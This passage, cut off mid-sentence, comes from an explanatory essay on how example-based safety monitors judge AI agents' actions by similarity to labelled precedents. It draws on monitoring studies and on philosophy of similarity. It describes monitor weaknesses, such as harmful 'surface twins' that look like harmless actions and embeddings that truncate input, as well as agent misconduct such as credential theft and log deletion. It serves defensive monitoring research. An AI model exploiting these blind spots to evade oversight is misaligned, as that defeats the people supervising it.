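# Choosing the similarity measure for AI safety monitors that judge actions by past cases, and who should choose it

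## How a monitor judges an AI action by comparing it with past cases

An example-based monitor is a safety system that judges each action an AI agent takes by comparing it with precedents, which are stored past cases already labeled harmful or harmless. AI agents are language models that act on other software by running commands, querying databases, installing programs and sending data over networks. The monitor checks each action, usually before it takes effect, and allows it, stops it or passes it to a person. The outcome depends on which precedents the action resembles, and therefore on the monitor's similarity measure, the rule that assigns a number to how alike two cases are.

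The method comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI much older than language models. *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (2026) lists its four steps as retrieval, reuse, revision and retention. In a monitor, retrieval finds the past cases most similar to the new action, and reuse applies their verdicts to it. Revision corrects a verdict that does not fit, and retention adds the newly judged case to the store.

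The usual alternative is a set of written rules, such as a pattern that blocks any command to delete a whole file system. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested 170 such rules on an independently built set of 189 agent actions, and they gave the right verdict on 48%. Adding a pack of hand-written rules for cloud systems raised that to 56% but did not help with database actions or software installation. The difficulty is surface twins, which are pairs of harmful and harmless actions that look almost the same but differ in purpose, destination or permission. An agent can use the same tool to post usage statistics to its own team's server or passwords to an attacker's, and a rule broad enough to block the second also blocks the first. Precedents are also quicker to change than a trained model. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for moderating prompts at Meta, estimates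 that updating a library of examples takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days or weeks. Surface twins also cause trouble for similarity measures, and how much depends on how the monitor is built.

### Recording and describing the action

The monitor starts from a record of the action. Yang's record contains the action's type (the channel it works through, such as a shell or a database), the tool, the exact text of the command or query, and parameters such as the destination and the credentials involved. It also includes a description, a session number and a time, but the verdict depends mainly on the first four items.

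The comparison can only use what is in the record. One of Yang's pairs of twins is a command that fetches a stored secret from a cluster of servers. An engineer's agent runs it to debug a fault, a hijacked agent runs it to steal the secret, and the two commands can be identical. When they are, no similarity measure can tell them apart by the text of the command, so the record has to include something about the task.

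The monitor then needs a description of the action that it can compare with others. One of the two common kinds is a list of features, which are properties of the action such as "used a credential it was not issued". People can write the list in advance, or a language model can describe each action. In *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a system for judging logs of agent behaviour, a language model reads each log and notes the setting, the type of risk and how the agent behaved, in whatever words suit the case.

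The other kind of description is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts can be compared as points in a space. Texts on related subjects tend to land near each other. Embeddings are attractive because nobody has to draw up a list of features, but the individual numbers have no names, so it is hard to tell what the description has left out. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports an example. The monitor kNNGuard uses a small model that turns any text into 384 numbers but reads only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). One test was to check an answer against a passage, with the passage placed first. In every input longer than 1,000 tokens, the limit cut off the question and the answer, so the embedding described only the passage. Even with the limit removed, comparing embeddings distinguished wrong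 answers from right ones only about as well as chance. Ronchetti's explanation is that embeddings of this sort are too coarse to capture whether an answer follows from a passage.

### The case library

The case library is the set of precedents that a monitor can compare an action with. Each entry needs at least a description and a verdict. Chen and colleagues store the original prompt, its label, its embedding and a written explanation of the label. Their main library has 3,484 safe examples and 3,566 unsafe ones, while kNNGuard uses 50 of each. In *SHE* (2026), each entry instead groups blocked and allowed cases on the same topic, so it shows both sides of a boundary.

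Someone has to label each past case as safe or unsafe. *HazardAuditor* (2026) compares the agent's tool calls with its task and labels a run unsafe if at least one call is an unauthorised action. If an agent meets a planted instruction to steal credentials and refuses, the run is safe, but if it tries to send the credentials, the run is unsafe even if the attempt fails. Models can also do the labelling, but their labels can be wrong. When Yang added one model's verdicts to the library without a check, 70% of the entries were correct. Admitting only the verdicts on which two models agreed raised that to 97% but discarded 38% of the candidates.

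In the example used from here on, an agent copies customer data and sends the copy outside the company. Its task calls for the copy and it logs its actions, but it uses a credential that nobody issued to it. This new action is N. The library holds two precedents, a harmful one (P) and a harmless one (Q). In the table, a 1 means the case has the feature.

| Feature | N (new) | P (harmful) | Q (harmless) |
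|---|---|---|---|
| copies customer data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sends it outside | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| uses a credential it was not issued | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| uses an issued credential | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the task calls for the copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| leaves a log | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| deletes the log | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reasonable people could disagree about N, because the agent did what the task required and hid nothing, but used access it had not been granted.

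### Two ways to measure likeness

For embeddings the standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one draws them as arrows from the same point:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with a = (3, 4) for one text and b = (4, 3) for another. The top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each arrow has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the bottom is 25 and the similarity is 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0 and opposite arrows score −1. The score depends only on direction, so doubling b to (8, 6) leaves it at 0.96.

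For lists of features a simpler measure will do. Weighted overlap is the weight of the features that two cases share, divided by the weight of all the features that appear in either:

$$\text{overlap}(a,b)=\frac{\text{weight of features in both } a \text{ and } b}{\text{weight of features in } a \text{ or } b}$$

A feature's weight is how much it counts in the comparison. If every feature has a weight of 1, N scores 3/6 = 0.50 with P, because they share three (the copying, the sending and the credential) of the six features found in either case. N and Q share four out of six, so N scores 4/6 = 0.67 with Q, which makes Q, the harmless case, the nearest precedent.

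Cosine similarity also works on the columns of ones and zeros in the table. It gives 3/(√5 × √4) = 0.67 for N with P and 4/(√5 × √5) = 0.80 for N with Q. The ranking is the same, but the scores are higher, which matters when a monitor compares a score with a fixed limit.

### Three ways to get from scores to a verdict

The simplest design copies the verdict of the nearest precedent. N is closest to Q, which is harmless, so the monitor lets N through. A less abrupt design, used by kNNGuard, takes a vote among the 13 nearest examples and weights each one by 1 divided by its distance, where distance is 1 minus the similarity. If only P and Q vote, and similarity is measured by overlap instead of cosine, P is at distance 1/2 and gets a weight of 2, while Q is at distance 1/3 and gets a weight of 3. The risk score for N is the harmful share of the total weight, 2/5 = 0.40, which is below the midpoint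 and therefore on the harmless side.

Copying the verdict from the most similar past case works badly where twins are common. On 98 actions whose danger lay in their purpose or destination, Yang found that the copied verdict was right about 58% of the time, roughly as often as always giving the most common verdict. Copying only from the very closest matches did not help, since the copied verdicts did not reach 95% accuracy at any level of similarity. An action's harmful twin is often its nearest neighbour, so a very high similarity score does not guarantee a correct verdict.

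A second design ignores the harmless precedents and raises an alarm when the new action's similarity to any harmful one exceeds a threshold. Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026) use this in *SHIELD* as the first stage of a defence against prompts that trick a language model into wasting computation. They compare each prompt with a store of known attacks and reject it if the highest cosine similarity exceeds 0.6. They chose that threshold using a set of 100 prompts, so that no harmless prompt set off the alarm. A lower threshold would catch more attacks early but would also reject more ordinary users' requests that resemble attacks.

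Under this design, the monitor judges N by its score with P, and Q has no effect. At a threshold of 0.6, N passes if the monitor uses overlap (0.50) but triggers the alarm if it uses cosine (0.67). The value 0.6 has little general significance because it suited one embedding and one kind of attack, but the example shows why a threshold set for one measure cannot be reused for another.

The third design gives the retrieved precedents to a language model, which reads them alongside the new action and judges it. The similarity measure then determines only which precedents the model reads. Chen and colleagues supply the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues first retrieve the eight closest cases by the embedding of the whole log. They then re-rank these by the embeddings of the three extracted features, with weights set by trial, and give the model the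 top three with written reasoning for each. On one set of agent logs, this method was 96.1% accurate, against 81.2% for the same model without precedents. Three random precedents gave 82.8%, so most of the gain came from choosing similar cases. Yang also found that the third design works better than copying. On the same 98 actions, a model was right 70% of the time when judging alone and 84% of the time with precedents that two models had agreed on.

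A model that reads P and Q could give more weight to the credential, which distinguishes N from Q, than to everything else, but models may not use precedents this sensibly. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models borderline refund, warranty and insurance requests together with three near-copies of each request, and changed either the recorded verdicts or the facts. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, switching the three verdicts from "deny" to "approve" without changing the facts raised approvals by 39 percentage points. When the precedents were near-copies of some other request under the same policy, the effect shrank to 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A stored verdict therefore influences that model mainly when its case is a very close match. The largest Claude and GPT models in the study,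 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no such tendency to follow the verdicts.

When the models saw the facts of precedents without the verdicts, precedents that plainly deserved approval made all six Claude and GPT models less likely to approve the new request, by 13 to 41 points. DeepSeek's handling of one request suggests why. A guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek called this a minor inconvenience and refused every time when the precedents involved flats with no hot water, or no water at all. Even when the verdicts were included and correct, Opus and Sol agreed with human reviewers less often with precedents picked by a keyword search than with no precedents. These tests used refund requests that were deliberately close calls, not agent actions. If the pattern carries over to agent actions, a library full of blatant thefts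 could make N look mild by comparison.

### What the harmless verdict on N rests on

N is closer to the harmless precedent, Q, by a single shared feature, which is that the task calls for the copy. That margin depends on decisions made before scoring, such as what the record includes. A monitor cannot tell from a command alone whether the task calls for the copy; it also needs the instructions that the agent received. Without them, that feature disappears from both N and Q, and N ties at 3/5 with both P and Q.

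The score also depends on how the list divides up the facts. "Leaves a log" and "deletes the log" are separate entries, so one difference between N and P adds two features to the bottom of the fraction. The difference in credentials does the same for N and Q. Weighting the features equally is also a choice. It makes an intact log count as much as an unissued credential, and a heavy enough weight on the credential would put P first. Another choice is to use a measure that gives the same score whether N is compared with P or P with N, which not every measure does.

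The monitor's judgment also depends on its library of past cases, which in this example holds one case of each kind. Ronchetti changed the library in kNNGuard, and little else, and got quite different results. With only short examples to compare with, the part of the monitor that works on a language model's internal activity ranked a harmful long prompt above a harmless one 55% of the time, close to guessing. Adding a second set of longer examples for longer prompts raised that to 72%. A one-sided library, with only safe or only unsafe cases, can do worse. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, scored chatbot responses by their cosine similarity to the average of known safe responses. On two collections with human labels, this ranked a safe response above an unsafe one between 46% and 55% of the time, depending on the collection and the embedding. With the same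 embeddings, using the difference between the safe average and the unsafe average raised the range to between 59% and 74%. Safe and unsafe replies to the same question share a topic, so closeness to the safe average can reflect the topic more than the safety. Kadadekar limits the finding to comparisons with a single average, so it does not show that every one-sided library fails.

Overlap also allows similarities to outweigh any difference, however serious. But under the labelling rule in *HazardAuditor*, one unauthorised call makes a run unsafe, regardless of the rest of the run. If using an unissued credential counts as unauthorised, a reviewer who followed that rule would label N harmful. N would then enter the library as a harmful precedent whose nearest neighbour is the harmless Q.

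## Why no measure of similarity is neutral

A similarity measure is informative only because it favours some properties over others. If the builder of a monitor tried to avoid choosing features and weights by counting every property of every action equally, any two different actions would come out exactly as alike as any other two.

### Alike in what respect

Nelson Goodman made the best-known case against similarity in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He argued that "a is like b" conveys very little unless we specify in what respect, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about where they are going and who owns them, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when.

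Another of Goodman's examples resembles the problem of surface twins. One glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but to a thirsty person the two glasses of water are more similar.

Goodman applied the same reasoning to actions. Someone told to "do that again" may reasonably ask whether that means swatting another fly or repeating the same dance movement. Likewise, one agent may email a customer list to an outsider while another uploads it to the outsider's server. A person tracking where data goes would count these as the same action, while a person tracking which programs agents use would count them as different.

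Naming the respect in which two cases are alike makes the word "alike" unnecessary. "N and P are alike in using a credential they were not issued" means only that both used such a credential. If one property settled every case, a monitor could apply a rule about that property and would not need a similarity measure. A measure is useful when several properties matter at once. Goodman pointed out that someone then has to weigh them, and that their importance can change quickly with the circumstances.

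Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Decock and Douven, in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, think this is too harsh. They argue that people compare things on many separate scales, such as colour, shape and time, and that the context determines which scales count and how far apart things lie on each. On this view, similarity depends on the context but is definite within one. Goodman partly agreed, since his essay ends by granting that judgements of likeness remain useful in everyday life. In conversation, though, the context usually determines which scales count without anyone stating them. The builder of a monitor has to write them into the system, or adopt an embedding whose makers chose them indirectly.

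### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that counting shared properties cannot determine the respects in which things should be compared. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson gives a careful version of the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*.

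Three objects are enough to show how it works. Suppose N, P and Q are the only actions there are. A predicate is anything that can be true or false of an action, and two predicates count as one if they are true of exactly the same actions. Each predicate is either true or false of N, and likewise of P and Q, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible predicates. The running example has a fact to match each one:

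| Predicate | N | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies customer data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| uses a credential it was not issued | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the task calls for the copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| assignment and access match (it has both or neither) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the task calls for the copy, but the credential is not an issued one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| deletes the log | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| uses an issued credential | 0 | 0 | 1 |
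| both leaves the log and deletes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exactly two predicates are true of both actions in each pair. One is the copying, which is true of all three actions, and the other is true of that pair alone. The second predicate is the unissued credential for N and P, the assignment for N and Q, and the match between assignment and access for P and Q. In every pair, two more predicates are true of the first action but not the second, and two are true of the second but not the first. Weighted overlap with equal weights is therefore 2/6 = 0.33 for every pair, whereas with the original list of features, N was closer to Q than to P.

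A larger case library does not help. With n distinguishable objects there are 2ⁿ predicates. If a predicate is true of both members of a pair, the only open question is which of the other n − 2 objects it is also true of, and there are 2ⁿ⁻² ways to answer that. The same count applies to predicates true of the first member but not the second, and to those true of the second but not the first. So the overlap is

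$$\frac{2^{n-2}}{2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}}=\frac{1}{3}$$

for any two different objects, however many there are.

The original list avoided this result because it was already a selection of features. Every feature had a weight of 1, but two of them, the assignment and the intact log, are true of N and Q and false of P. Only one feature is true of just N and P, and none is true of just P and Q. So the resemblance between N and Q counted twice as much as the one between N and P, and anything that only P and Q have in common didn't count at all.

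### Keeping only the real properties

Whether a predicate looks simple or contrived depends on the vocabulary one starts with. An auditor checking whether access rights keep up with people's and agents' assignments would record "assignment and access match", which might otherwise seem too contrived for anyone to record. To this auditor, N is the case that differs from the others, because its employer gave it a job without the access to do it. The auditor could even treat "assignment and access match" and "the task calls for the copy" as the basic facts. "Uses an issued credential" would then be the contrived predicate, true when the two basic facts are both true or both false.

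Some philosophers reply that only certain predicates name real properties, whatever vocabulary people use. Blumson shows that several ways of choosing those predicates do not help. Excluding predicates that are true of nothing removes the last row of the table, which no pair shared. Keeping only the most specific descriptions, each true of just one of the three actions, leaves no two actions sharing anything, so every pair scores 0.

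The philosopher David Armstrong's intermediate proposal, that "and" can join two real properties into a third but "or" cannot, fails too. Suppose N has the properties "copies customer data" and "sends it outside". Then it also has the joint property "copies customer data and sends it outside". But "copies customer data" is logically equivalent to "copies customer data, or copies customer data and sends it outside", which uses "or" to join the first property to the joint one. Armstrong's rule forbids this unless those two are the same property. The same reasoning applies to every property N has, so N has only one property, and different actions again have nothing in common.

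Blumson therefore recommends weighting properties, which can do everything a restricted list can, since a weight of zero leaves a property out. Logic limits the weights a little, but still leaves a very wide range. A property made with "and" should weigh at least as much as each of its parts, and one made with "or" should weigh no more than each of its parts. For example, "sends data outside with an unissued credential" should count for at least as much as "sends data outside". Philosophers also disagree about where weights come from. Goodman thought they reflect what matters to people, whereas David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others. Lewis's clearest examples were the charges and masses of particles, which are not useful for comparing database queries.

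Biologists once tried to classify organisms without making such choices. *Similarity* (2010), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, describes the numerical taxonomy of the 1960s and 1970s, which aimed to group organisms by computer without relying on any theory. The groups changed when researchers compressed the data into different summary dimensions. Researchers also had to decide how similar the members of a group must be. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, while other biologists used 90%, 95% or even 99%. The methods proved very useful for the narrower job of comparing genetic sequences.

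### Standards from evolution and science

People often agree about which things are more alike than others. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that people are born with a sense of likeness, which natural selection favoured because it helped their ancestors predict events. This sense is not always a good guide to how the world works. Quine wrote that "color is king in our innate quality space" but matters little in the universe at large.

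*Naturalizing Kinds*, by Khalidi, explains that Quine expected each science to replace this general sense of likeness with a precise relation of its own. Chemists would compare samples by their molecules, and biologists organisms by their ancestors or genes. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine wrote that things are similar in the scientific sense to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine".

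A useful test for a monitor, based on interchangeability, is whether replacing one action with another would leave the harm the same. An email and an upload to the same outsider pass this test, but replacing a friendly destination with a hostile one fails it. Applying the test requires a theory of harm, which includes decisions about who may do what. N's credential counts as unissued only because the company did not issue it, whereas the molecules chemists find in a sample don't depend on such decisions.

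The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill also looked for a neutral standard. Mill accepted that a property's importance usually depends on one's aims. His example was that geologists sort fossils by period, while zoologists sort them by family. But he also thought that some properties were important apart from any purpose, namely those that would most impress a spectator who knew everything about the objects and had no special interest in any of it. Khalidi calls this a wrong turn and would judge importance by what a science needs its categories to do, such as support predictions. The ugly duckling theorem supports Khalidi's criticism, because a spectator who knew every property and cared about them all equally would find all pairs of objects equally alike.

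### How comparing brings out respects

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for similarity*, agree with Goodman that anyone who relies on similarity must be able to say in which respects things are similar. But they think that the process of comparing two things largely determines those respects, and they support this with experiments. Decock and Douven quote their analogy with a pair of dancers. Each dancer has preferred styles, but the performance depends on how the two interact. Similarly, in some comparisons one thing leads and the other follows.

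If this is right, the respects are much less arbitrary than Goodman's argument suggests. *The role of similarity in categorization* similarly concludes that similarity is constrained enough to explain at least part of how people form many categories. But constraints that come from the comparison change when an action is compared with a different case. N could look suspicious next to Q, the harmless precedent, because its unissued credential stands out as the only difference between them on the original list. When N is compared with P, the harmful precedent, its intact log and legitimate assignment also stand out, which could make it look innocent.

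A fixed formula such as weighted overlap can compare cases only in the respects its builder listed in advance. A language model that reads the precedents may pick out other respects, but the builder then has less control over which ones it uses.

### Shepard's law

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that one mathematical law describes how people and animals generalize, meaning how strongly they expect a new thing to have the same consequence as a familiar one. Under this law, generalization falls exponentially with distance:

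$$g(d)=e^{-kd}$$

Here d is the psychological distance between the two things, and k sets how fast generalization falls. With k = 1, generalization drops from 1 at distance 0 to 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2. The distances come from multidimensional scaling, which arranges things as points so that the ones people treat as alike lie close together.

Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarise the reasoning behind the curve. Suppose a person eats a berry, falls ill and wonders which other berries are harmful. The first berry must lie in some region of harmful berries, but the person does not know the region's position, size or shape. For simplicity, let berries vary along a single line and let the region be 1, 2 or 4 units long with equal probability. If every position that includes the first berry is equally likely, a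 region of length s also includes a berry at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is greater than s. Averaged over the three lengths, the probability is 0.42 at distance 1, 0.17 at distance 2 and 0.08 at distance 3. It falls more slowly as distance increases because only the largest regions include distant berries. With a suitable continuous distribution of lengths, the curve is exactly exponential.

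*The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends the evidence for the law beyond simple laboratory stimuli, with judgements from 2,406 people in the United States on three sets of natural images. Human judgements of likeness therefore have a regular structure, which a builder can use. But the law does not determine the distances. Suppose kNNGuard weighted each precedent by e⁻ᵏᵈ instead of 1/d, where d is its distance from N. With P at distance 1/2 and Q at distance 1/3, the risk score for N would be 0.46 if k = 1 and 0.16 if k = 10. It would stay below 0.5 for every positive k, because the exponential curve never gives a farther precedent more weight than a nearer one. Only a change in the distances can put P ahead of Q, and the distances depend on the features.

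Goodman also questioned whether laboratory measurements can settle the distances. Even a single quality such as musical pitch can be ordered in more than one reasonable way. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it, but in another sense it is more like the C an octave above. Goodman thought laboratory experiments on likeness create a standard at least as much as they record one. The same concern applies to a monitor fitted to people's ratings, because the ratings depend partly on how the question is worded and which cases are selected.

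### Features rest on likeness too

Comparing actions by a list of features may not make the comparison more objective, even when a feature sounds like a plain fact, such as whether an agent used an unissued credential. *On the similarity of features* (1988) criticizes the psychologist Amos Tversky's model, which scores likeness by shared and distinctive features. The paper argues that people identify features by judging what is similar to what, so nobody can define the features in advance and apart from context. Explaining similarity by shared features would then be circular.

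In Goodman's example, a handwritten "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A", yet "a" and "A" are the same letter. Goodman could say only that all the a's are alike in being a's. Credentials raise the same problem. An agent might use a password that its whole team shares, a token that expired an hour ago, or access that another agent passed on to it. Someone has to judge whether such a case is enough like the clear examples of an unissued credential, but the table records only the resulting 1 or 0.

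Features are still useful, even though the objection rules them out as a neutral starting point. Whether an expired token counts as issued is a much narrower question than whether N is more like P or Q, and a company can answer it once, write the answer down and apply it to every case. Embeddings also depend on judgements of likeness, but those judgements come from a model's training and are harder to find and correct.

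### Whether the danger carries over

Even if everyone agreed that N is more like Q than like P, that similarity might not be a reason to expect N to be harmless. Philosophers call a property projectible if finding it in known cases is a reason to expect it in new ones. If a copper wire in a drawer conducts electricity, we have good reason to expect other copper to conduct it too, but no reason to expect other copper to be in a drawer.

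Goodman illustrated the difficulty with a graph of measurements that lie on a straight line. The next point might continue the line, but wherever it falls, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier points. So the future will always resemble the past in some way, which doesn't help us predict it. Goodman's most famous example is the invented word "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about the rest. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language. He proves a theorem that covers both.

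A case library can contain a property like grue by accident. Suppose every harmful precedent came from a staged attack on a test server, and every harmless one ran elsewhere. "Runs on the test server" would pick out the harmful cases perfectly. A measure that weighted that property heavily would do very well on the library but miss a real theft on any other machine.

Some groupings support better inferences about their members than others. The botanist Linnaeus sorted plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. According to Khalidi, Mill objected that plants with the same number have little else in common, so we can infer very little else about a plant from its group. Sorting agent actions by the tool they use can have the same weakness, since actions that look alike but differ in important ways often share a tool.

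How well a precedent supports a prediction also depends on the property being predicted. A bear is the better precedent for a question about a whale's lungs, because their anatomy is more alike, but a tuna is the better precedent for a question about its swimming, because they move in a more similar way. Heit's *Features of Similarity and Category-Based Induction* applies Tversky's model to this effect and to several others that psychologists find when people reason from some members of a category to others. For example, typical members support stronger conclusions than unusual ones, and varied examples support broader conclusions than near-copies do. Five near-copies of one incident offer much less support than five independent precedents, but a simple vote among the nearest five precedents counts both groups as five.

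The verdict "harmful" can combine several properties that extend differently to new cases. P involved access that nobody had granted, a copy that nobody had requested and an attempt to hide the evidence. N shares the ungranted access, so P is a good reason to expect that N broke the company's access rules. But it is a poor reason to expect that N's agent was stealing, because the agent's task required the copy and its log is intact. Similarly, Shepard and Kannappan define each region of harmful things by a particular consequence. They predict that as people learn which other things have that consequence, their generalizations will follow the consequence's actual probability more closely. For a monitor, that means checking the measure against cases with known outcomes and keeping the resemblances that predict the danger in question.

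Such checks can show that one measure is better than another for a stated purpose, but someone has to state the purpose first. A monitor meant to catch breaches of access rules should compare the credentials first, which makes P the closest precedent to N. A monitor meant to catch theft should give more weight to the task and the log, which makes Q the closest. Data on N, P and Q cannot determine which monitor the company ought to have, so the people responsible have to decide.

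## Choosing which features count and how much

A company that has decided which danger its monitor should catch still has to choose which features to record and how much weight to give each. The choice of features comes first, because weights cannot make up for a missing feature. If a harmful action and a harmless one have the same recorded features, they get the same scores under any weighting.

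### Fixed signatures and intent

In *AgentTrust*, Yang sorts dangerous actions into two types. Some contain a fixed signature, a piece of text that harmless actions almost never contain, such as a private key written into a program or a setting that lets anyone on the internet read a storage folder. Others are dangerous because of their intent, and these look similar to harmless actions.

Yang argues that no number of rules can handle the second type, because a rule responds only to the text. Yang tested this with the extra pack of rules for cloud systems, which was written using practice sets that contained the same kinds of threat. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in each category of the 189 test actions, next to the score of Claude Opus 4.8, a language model that judged the same actions.

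| Category | Yang's label | Original rules | With extra rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| databases | intent | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| software packages | intent | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| system monitoring | intent | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| build and deployment | intent | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| outgoing network traffic | intent | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| cloud permissions and secrets | mixed | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| files and configuration | mixed | 50 | 58 | 79 |
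| shell commands that keep an attacker's access | signature | 73 | 77 | 82 |

The extra rules left three of the intent-dependent categories unchanged, and the language model did far better on all three. But two other categories with the same label rose by 12 and 13 points, and Yang counts those two among the categories with stable signatures when discussing the results, so the labels are only a rough guide. The extra rules were also worth having, since they cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 53% to 33% without adding false alarms. The better argument for Yang's view is the pair of identical commands that fetch a secret, because no rule about the text could tell them apart.

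The original rules were right about 95% of the time on 630 actions of the kinds Yang wrote them for, but only about half as often on the 189 new ones. Anyone who picks features by looking through familiar cases runs the same risk of choosing features that work less well on new cases.

Yang's list of what separates each pair of twins is more useful for building a similarity measure than the two labels are. In one pair, a database query reads 100 rows to answer a user's question, while its twin copies the whole table of users to an outside server, so the monitor should record how much data leaves and where it goes. In another, a command installs a well-known package, while its twin installs a package with a nearly identical name that runs an attacker's code during installation. The attack isn't visible in the command, so the monitor would have to examine the package.

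In a third pair, both agents upload a file to company-approved storage, but one file is a finished program and the other is full of stolen passwords. The feature "sends data to an approved destination" is true of both. A monitor that recorded this feature and ignored the file's contents would score the theft as very similar to the harmless upload.

On Yang's 98 intent-dependent actions, copying the verdict from the most similar stored case was unreliable with plain text matching and remained unreliable with a neural embedding.

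Precedents helped more when a language model read them. They raised the score from 70% to 84%, but only when limited to verdicts on which two models agreed. Precedents with a model's own unchecked verdicts gave only 72% and lowered the score in the system monitoring category from 81% to 78%. Precedents with correct verdicts gave 79%.

Correct verdicts helped less than agreed ones, which is odd because Yang treats the score with correct verdicts as the ceiling. The gap is about five verdicts across 98 actions, so chance could explain it. The rise from 70% to 84% is about 14 verdicts and less likely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single researcher, one small collection of actions and one way of checking verdicts. The labels look sound, because a second person relabelled all 189 actions without seeing Yang's labels and mostly agreed with them.

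### Features of consequence

Another approach is to record what an action could lead to. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, describe an agent's run with three features:

- data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on a scale from none through public, internal and sensitive data to credentials
- tool escalation, the most powerful ability it has used so far, from reading only through writing files and running code to using the network
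- reversibility, whether someone could undo its actions fully, partly or not at all.

The first two can only rise during a run, because an agent can't undo having read a password. Twelve rules, applied in order, turn each combination into one of five risk levels. Reading sensitive data is a mild risk by itself, but the risk is critical if the agent has also used the network, and if nobody can undo the result, the run counts as a violation.

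These features suit a monitor because they ignore differences that don't affect the harm. Emailing data to an outsider and uploading the same data to the same outsider get the same description. The features also accumulate, which helps when harm builds up over several steps. In one of Dhodapkar and Pishori's examples, an agent searches customer records, reads customers' emails, saves them to a file and sends the team a summary with the raw data still in it. A monitor that checked each step separately might approve all four.

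But these features leave out permission. Suppose customer data counts as sensitive and nobody can recall a copy once it has left the company. Then N, P and Q all count as violations, and every pair has an overlap of 1 because all three cases have identical features. A monitor with only these features would stop Q, an authorised export, as readily as P. Consequence features describe how much is at stake, and the company needs other features, such as the credential and the assignment, to determine whether anyone allowed the action.

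Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge a related limit in their monitor, which records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but does not check the email's contents. An agent that removed the private details would still count as having leaked them. All 100 runs of their research and communication tasks counted as violations, though some of those agents may have done nothing wrong.

In a test on simulated office tasks, the monitor looked up how often earlier runs on the same kind of task, at the same risk level, had led to a violation. On 72 new runs it caught 95% of the violations and raised false alarms on 12% of the safe runs. A language model that judged one step at a time caught 53%, with false alarms on 38%. The comparison favours the monitor, because the scheme of features and rules behind it also determined which runs were labelled as violations. The test therefore mostly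 measures how well the monitor predicts violations as the scheme defines them, and gives much less evidence about whether the definition is right.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also removed each feature in turn and measured how well the rest predicted an agent's next risk level. Without tool escalation, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.4%. Without data exposure, it rose to 80.9%, but they kept that feature. In their tasks, agents that read sensitive data nearly always went on to use more powerful tools, so data exposure added little predictive information beyond tool escalation. Without data exposure, though, the monitor could not distinguish running code on public data from running code with access to passwords. A builder who kept only the features that improved prediction would have dropped part of the definition of harm.

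The chance of a violation at a given risk level can also depend on the kind of task. An agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of reaching a violation within five steps in research and communication tasks, but less than 5% in system administration and debugging. A single weight for "has read sensitive data" would be too low for the first kind of task or too high for the second.

### Recording a scale as features

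Data exposure has five levels, whereas every feature of N, P and Q is either present or absent. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) shows how to treat a scale as a set of nested features. The monitor can record "at least public", "at least internal", "at least sensitive" and "credentials", so that levels closer together on the scale share more features. An agent that has read sensitive data has the first three features and one that has read credentials has all four, so their overlap is 3/4. An agent that has read only public data has one feature, so its overlap with the agent that read credentials is 1/4.

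With this coding, if each of the four nested features has a weight of 1, data exposure can count for up to 4, four times as much as an unissued credential. The builder can prevent this by giving each nested feature a weight of 1/4. Using equal weights is also a choice, because it makes the step from public to internal data as large as the step from sensitive data to credentials.

### What a weight says

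With every weight at 1, N was closer to the harmless precedent, Q, than to the harmful one, P. Suppose the builder gives "uses a credential it was not issued" a weight of w and leaves the rest alone. N and P share the copying, the sending and the credential. N and Q share the copying, the sending, the assignment and the intact log. The scores become

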